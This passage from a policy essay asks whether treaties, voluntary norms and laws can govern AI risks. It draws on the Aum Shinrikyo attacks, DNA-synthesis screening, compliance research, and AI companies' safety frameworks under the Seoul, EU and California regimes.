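His preference for existing treaties has support. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that the Biological Weapons Convention can adapt to new technology because it defines a weapon by its intended purpose. A pathogen designed with AI for an attack is already illegal. The Carnegie Endowment recommends both strengthening the Convention and creating new frameworks that cover non-state actors. The new frameworks matter because a general ban does not specify which orders a laboratory supplier must refuse.

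The weakest part of Lewis's article is its history. He writes that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. But the Japanese army used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. If the subway car refers to Tokyo in 1995, the weapon was sarin, which is chemical rather than biological.

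### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war, released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people, one of whom died of her injuries 25 years later, and harmed thousands. Aum had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994.

The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money, a purpose-built plant and front companies that bought its chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature in 1993 but did not take effect until April 1997, and Japan then had no law against making sarin. Police found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound in late 1994, months before the subway attack. Within five weeks of the attack, Japan passed a law banning chemical weapons and controlling their ingredients, and another specifically on sarin.

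If those laws had existed in 1994, the traces alone would have been evidence of a crime and a reason to search the compound. Suppliers might also have reported the front companies' large orders. The lack of such laws was only one obstacle, however. Police already had the Matsumoto killings to investigate, but they were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation.

International inspectors would probably not have found the plant, because routine inspections cover sites that governments declare. Another state could have demanded a challenge inspection, but no state has ever done so. Controls on chemicals are also better at exposing production by the tonne, which Aum was planning, than the few litres it used on the subway. The treaty and the national laws that implement it could plausibly have prevented a much larger attack, but could not have ruled out a small one.

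The record since 1997 shows the same limits. Islamic State made mustard agent in parts of Iraq and Syria where no government could enforce the ban. The Syrian government used sarin in 2017, after joining the treaty.

Aum's biological programme is a harder case for those who believe legal bans work. Japan made biological weapons a crime in 1982, and Aum tried to make them anyway. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody became seriously ill. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed former members for their 2011 study *Aum Shinrikyo*, found that the biological programme failed while the chemical one got much further. Aum's lack of skill protected the public from its biological weapons more than the law did.

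This is where AI could matter most. Lewis argues that AI does not remove the practical difficulties of using a biological weapon or the danger of infecting oneself. That danger may restrain an army but is less likely to deter a cult that welcomes the end of the world. The evidence on skill is incomplete. Fattahi (2026) relays the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This does not show that any terrorist has used one successfully.

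### Frequent and catastrophic harm

Suppose attackers make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows how that chance changes under different assumptions.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
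| No control | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| A control halves the success rate | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| The same control, but AI doubles the number of attempts | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| A control deters nine attackers in ten | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

A control that halves the success rate also halves the average damage from ordinary fraud or data breaches, which is an excellent result for a crime policy. But if one success could kill millions of people, the same control leaves a 39% chance of disaster. It would have to cut the success rate by about 95% to bring that chance below 5%.

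The third row reflects what the NCSC reported about hacking. AI can cancel the benefit of a control by letting attackers try more often, even if no single attack is more sophisticated.

Nobody knows the true numbers for biological terrorism, where serious attempts have been rare. Attempts also may not be independent, since other groups could learn from one group's success.

### Suppliers as chokepoints

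Few would-be bioterrorists could make long stretches of DNA themselves, so many would have to order them from a company. The company can screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done this voluntarily since 2009.

Voluntary screening leaves gaps. In an authorised test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A Microsoft-led study by Wittmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that AI can create another gap by redesigning a harmful protein so that its DNA no longer resembles anything in the screening database. After suppliers updated their software, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

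Screening DNA orders costs money and annoys customers, so a careful supplier can lose business to a careless one. A common international rule would remove that disadvantage and cover customers who order from abroad. It would also have to cover desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, by requiring either screening built into the machine or a licence for the buyer.

Providers of closed AI models are a chokepoint too. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems and its investigators identified them. The number does not show how many attackers escaped notice. A banned customer may also move to a competitor unless providers share warnings. Sharing them raises privacy problems and could shut an innocent person out of every provider at once.

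The NCSC found that attackers relied on cheap open models and on people who illegally resell access to closed ones. An agreement could require providers to look for these resellers and states to prosecute them. It could not restore control over open models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Attack software is an even weaker chokepoint. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers. The Budapest convention requires states to punish people who distribute hacking tools for criminal use, but it exempts tools for authorised testing, the declared purpose of ARTEX.

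Synthetic DNA is easier to control because a supplier has to make and ship a physical product. Suppose every attacker in the example of 100 attempts needed synthetic DNA, and screening stopped 97% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to about 3%. If one attacker in ten could buy from a supplier that did not screen, the chance would be about 12%.

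## What shared norms can do without enforcement

Some DNA suppliers follow a voluntary norm of screening their orders, and supporters of the Manchester Compact hope that frontier developers would follow shared norms too. Doubters can cite the same case, since nearly all the suppliers that researchers tested still shipped fragments of a dangerous virus. Scholars of international law have long asked whether promises without penalties change much, and researchers have now begun to measure what AI companies did after making such promises.

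### How a norm works without penalties

If ten AI companies each say that they test their models responsibly, nobody can compare them. But if all ten promise to publish the results of certain tests before release, anyone can see when a company breaks that promise, and critics can point to the missing report without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 worked partly in this way. It was not a treaty and carried no penalties, but it included a promise by the Soviet Union and 34 other states to respect human rights. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to record Soviet breaches, and in January 1977 dissidents in Czechoslovakia cited the Act in a manifesto, Charter 77. The authorities imprisoned many of these people, but Western governments could raise their cases at follow-up conferences that Moscow had agreed to attend. Historians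 still disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule.

Critics of AI companies use voluntary commitments in the same way. Emails released by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a legal institute at New York University, include one from December 2024 asking Amazon for a statement on its progress. The email cited two agreements Amazon had signed, one with the White House and one on elections, and said that a public report would cover every signatory. Without the signatures, Amazon could have replied that it had never promised anything.

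Norms also reach companies through their investors and customers. Norway's government pension fund excluded Singapore Technologies in 2002 for making anti-personnel landmines, although Singapore had not joined the treaty that bans them. In 2015 the group's engineering company said it no longer made the mines, and the fund later lifted the exclusion. The company may have had other reasons to stop. A hospital or ministry could similarly refuse to buy AI from any supplier without a published safety policy, and would not need a new law to do so.

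The damage to a company's reputation depends on who is watching. Three-quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so one more broken promise may not change many minds. Researchers with scarce skills are a more important audience, because they can resign and work for a competitor.

Publicity can also help those who break a norm. Stephen Chaudoin argues in a working paper, summarised on the political scientists' blog Duck of Minerva (2013), that people who profit from a breach will defend it harder once an international body has pointed it out. If an expert panel announced that a model was unsafe, for instance, campaigners would use the finding, but the developer might also spend more on lobbying. The net effect depends on which side has more money and better access to the government.

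### How norms spread and how they weaken

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes three stages in the life of a norm. A norm emerges when committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. After a tipping point it cascades, as other governments adopt it to gain respect or avoid standing out. In the last stage people internalise the norm and follow it without debate, as they now do in most countries with votes for women.

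Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have accepted it. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and some 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink added that some states matter more than others, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

More than 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, which may be enough states for AI safety to have passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point for norms. But the declaration required nothing, so its endorsers accepted AI safety as a topic more than they accepted any rule. The critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China. An AI norm also needs the support of a few companies, which Finnemore and Sikkink do not count.

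A norm cascade can also reverse. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they wanted mines for their own defence. AI norms can fade more quietly. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that the G7 group of rich democracies updated its voluntary reporting system for AI developers in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts from their June summit.

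Research on nuclear and chemical weapons offers the best evidence that a norm can restrain powerful states for decades. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. Fear of retaliation is a weak explanation, because neither enemy had nuclear weapons. She found in the records of American decisions that some officials thought using them was wrong, and others expected the public and allied governments to be horrified.

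Sceptics point to more practical reasons, such as a lack of suitable targets and the risk of drawing in the Soviet Union. The public's aversion may also be weaker than officials assumed. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, published in 2017, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

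The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but provided no inspectors. Both sides had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefields of Europe. Richard Price attributes this partly to a taboo against gas that did not extend to equally cruel weapons. The obvious alternative explanation is fear of retaliation. Jeffrey Legro compared the ban on gas with two other restraints of the period, on attacking merchant ships without warning and on bombing civilians. Only the ban on gas held. He argued that the habits and preferences of each country's armed forces explained the difference better than the wording of the rules.

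Both taboos concern acts that are hard to hide. Everyone would know of a nuclear explosion within hours, but a company can train a dangerous AI model in secret. A norm is therefore more likely to constrain public acts, such as releasing a model without a safety report, than activity inside a data centre, where it would need some form of verification.

### Keeping promises and choosing easy ones

Scholars of international law have argued for more than thirty years about what compliance proves. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated.

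"On Compliance" gives several reasons to assume that governments will usually keep their treaty commitments. Governments accept only treaties that suit them, and often discover what suits them during the negotiations. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits every week. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". The same could be true inside an AI company, where a manager who wants to skip a promised test has to explain why.

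Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. They attribute them to vague wording, to governments that lack the money or staff to comply, and to social or economic changes that nobody controls. They recommend clearer rules, technical help and openness, with little use of punishment. A small AI developer might likewise break a promise to test for biological risks because it could not hire a biologist.

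Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but argue that this is weak evidence that treaties change what states do. In their analogy, a school board member attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, counts equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music, and states may likewise choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

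Downs and colleagues call the size of that change the depth of cooperation, and use a model to show why deep agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A country that cheats gains until the other raises its tariffs in response. If the agreed cut is 5%, two rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37%, and only if each believes that a single violation would end cooperation forever.

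The same problem makes compliance rates a poor measure of AI commitments. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a description of each new model, and nine already do so. If all ten comply, the rate is 100%, but the promise has changed only one company's behaviour. Now suppose the ten promise to delay a risky model by six months, which none would have done otherwise. If only four keep the promise, the rate is 40%, but the promise has changed four companies' behaviour.

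Later research has shown how hard it is to tell whether accepting a rule changes a country's behavior or whether the country would have followed it anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence in 2005 and concluded that much of the difference came from which countries had accepted the rule.

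Realists, who stress power, and scholars who stress norms overlap more than their slogans suggest. In a 1998 review of the field, Simmons observed that leading realists admit compliance is fairly widespread, while scholars who stress norms do not rule out coercion. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal penalties, but each side expected the other to respond to a serious violation. An AI agreement with no enforcement clause could work the same way between Washington and Beijing. It would work less well for a country whose defection neither of them noticed or cared about.

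### A review of 224 treaty studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the largest attempt to find out whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. According to an interview with Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, those studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

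The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, pollution and child labour. To combine them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's policy summary of the research, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

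Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better treaty results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" unless they deal with trade or finance. This is a bad sign for the Manchester Compact, whose guardrails rely on openness and independent checks, with no announced penalties.

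Poirier and Hoffman also found that studies of the effect of signing a treaty reported larger changes than studies of ratification, while studies of entry into force found none. This supports the case for norms. They suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure before the law applies. Governments may also change their policy first and sign afterwards. Treaties from smaller forums seemed to do better too, which slightly favours the G20 over the United Nations.

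The averages are only a rough guide to how well treaties work. A Z-statistic shows how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, but not whether it is large. An effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 and an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 both have a Z-statistic of 2. An average for all environmental treaties can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol.

The selection problem that Downs and colleagues described also affects most of the 224 studies. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, where it was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards. But nearly every country has joined this convention, so researchers have almost no outsiders to compare with its members. The evidence on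 enforcement is open to a similar doubt, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists policy area and type of enforcement among the differences the team would examine, so the finding about enforcement came from a comparison planned in advance. Even if the true effect of many treaties is small rather than zero, the review means that anyone who expects an AI agreement without penalties to work should be able to say why it would differ from most of the treaties that researchers have measured.

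OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* gives the usual answer, replying to Eric Posner, a law professor who had argued that human rights law was failing. It accepts much of his account of poor compliance but denies that this makes the law useless. It argues that to show the law is useless, Posner would have to compare the actual world with one that never had it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

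The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, shows how difficult that comparison is. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament, and the others promised not to acquire the weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including four outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

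Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the treaty has prevented 11 cases if 20 countries would have them without it, but only one if ten would. Kennedy's figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast, and other factors also limited the spread. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Bombs were also expensive, and many governments never wanted them. Sweden had studied how to build them for two decades before it signed in 1968, but its politicians had been turning against the idea for years.

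States with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted statistically for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue the weapons. This is evidence that the treaty helped, but it depends on how well their methods captured governments' intentions, which governments tend to hide.

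The NPT is also only a partial example of a norm without enforcement because, as Dai points out, its inspectors carry out routine and special inspections, while most human rights bodies have nothing comparable. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the world learned its full extent only after the 1991 war. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections. They could strengthen an AI treaty after failures in the same way if the first secret project did not succeed.

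### How far AI companies kept their promises

Researchers can now test some AI commitments. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary promises from seven companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and then discussed the rest.

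The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The results for single promises are more revealing:

| Promise | Average score or share of companies |
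|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Mark or trace AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Let outsiders report flaws, with rewards | 34% |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

The companies did best where keeping their promises required the least sacrifice. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Eight of the 16 made no sound or image models, so they passed the second test without doing anything, though the companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern.

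The low scores are harder to interpret. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company that protects its weights well has a reason not to explain how. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The study also gives a second average for weight security, 23%, which cannot be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, making the highest possible average 21%.

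Wang and colleagues could not tell how many of their points the companies would have earned without the promises. They found that the White House had created no system for monitoring the promises. The promises still made the study possible, because the researchers took the wording of all 30 questions from them.

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and by late 2025 twelve of the twenty had published their frameworks, but Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not.

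*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or said when it would stop development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure the quality of the plans against a demanding standard, not whether the companies followed them.

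Some companies were clearly late. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The critics had a text to cite, but no one had the authority to decide who was right.

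### From promise to law, and partly back again

Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of an AI norm that became law. The evaluators who later formed METR developed the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The British government asked other companies for similar documents before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

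| Date | Step | What a company risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its own framework | Criticism |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul | Criticism |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for general-purpose models | From August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

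The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can show they comply. It asks for a written safety framework much like those promised in Seoul. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to them. A company that follows the code sends its framework to the EU's AI Office but may have to publish only a summary.

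Under California's law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework and follow it. It must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. Most leading American developers are based in California or do business there, so this one state's law makes mandatory for them much of what the Seoul text left voluntary. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

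A law that demands no more than current practice can still prevent practice from getting worse, though a follower of Downs and colleagues would call it shallow. Anthropic supported the Californian bill, which it said would formalize what leading developers already did. It warned that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety work to compete.

Companies were already weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while less careful rivals carried on. Both changes follow from the incentives in the stag hunt, where a developer holds back only if it expects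 the others to do so. They are evidence that the norm was weakest when rivals were pressing ahead, which is the situation safety campaigners wanted it for.

The California law did not prevent Anthropic's change. It lets a company rewrite its framework as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires a company to follow its current framework but does not set how strict that framework must be.

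It does give critics more power than the Seoul text did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The accusation resembled the one against Google six months earlier, but this time the state's attorney general could investigate and ask a court for a fine.

Supporters of voluntary commitments had hoped they would lead to law in this way. Several people told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that such promises were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let lawmakers see possible rules in action. The history of safety frameworks supports this view. It took about two years and four months to get from one company's document to an enforceable duty, while the Council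 of Europe's convention was adopted longer ago than that and has still not taken effect. But legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had to create that duty, and no equivalent law covers every frontier developer.

### Legal action and false assurance

Four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, two international lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026), argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a Yale professor, was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Barack Obama.

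The Oxford Process is an attempt to make progress when governments are stuck. Koh and other lawyers began it during the Covid-19 pandemic as a series of statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 experts signed each statement. Koh said at an event reported by Harvard Law School that the lawyers went ahead on their own because other groups working on such norms "were all stalemated". They plan to cover AI as well. The statements are not binding, but a government's legal adviser can cite them immediately.

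This approach depends on the view that current law already covers much of what states do with AI. An article in Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force to any weapon, whatever its technology, and argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new inventions. States also have a long-standing duty not to knowingly let people use their territory to harm other states, which could apply to a government that shelters AI-assisted hackers. Such general rules are much less helpful for deciding how a private company should test a model. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that international governance of AI may be desirable, but questions whether international law is the right tool for it.

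Some critics think weak agreements do harm as well as too little good, because people may relax when a problem appears to have an owner. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's pledge can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Conservationists have had the same problem. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* examined nature reserves that cross national borders. The existing system ranked a reserve as successfully established if governments had signed a formal agreement, even though the signature revealed little about what happened there.

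The American chemical industry's experience suggests that promises without penalties may not change behaviour. Its trade association started a safety programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to accept its principles, but at first nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed them, and the association expelled no one. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. They found no sign that membership had led to faster improvement, and members may even have improved more slowly. Poor performers had good reason to join because membership made them look like the careful companies.

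Weak promises may also displace stronger rules. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2019). All three groups became less eager for strict regulation when told about a modest voluntary programme by companies, especially if every company in the industry had joined. A Manchester Compact signed by every frontier developer could have the same effect. The British government has already put the search for an international agreement ahead of its own AI law.

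Former heads of state and AI researchers similarly said in 2025 that voluntary commitments were not enough and that companies had left many unfulfilled, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI*. They called for governments to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026, which governments have not done.

Displacement does not always happen, as the history of safety frameworks shows, and the wording of a commitment can make it less likely. The companies that made the White House commitments said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, which presented the commitments as temporary from the start. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would show success, and require each company to report after six months on what it has done, including what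 it changed because of the commitment. If leaders adopted this reporting requirement in Manchester in November 2027, the first reports would be due in May 2028.
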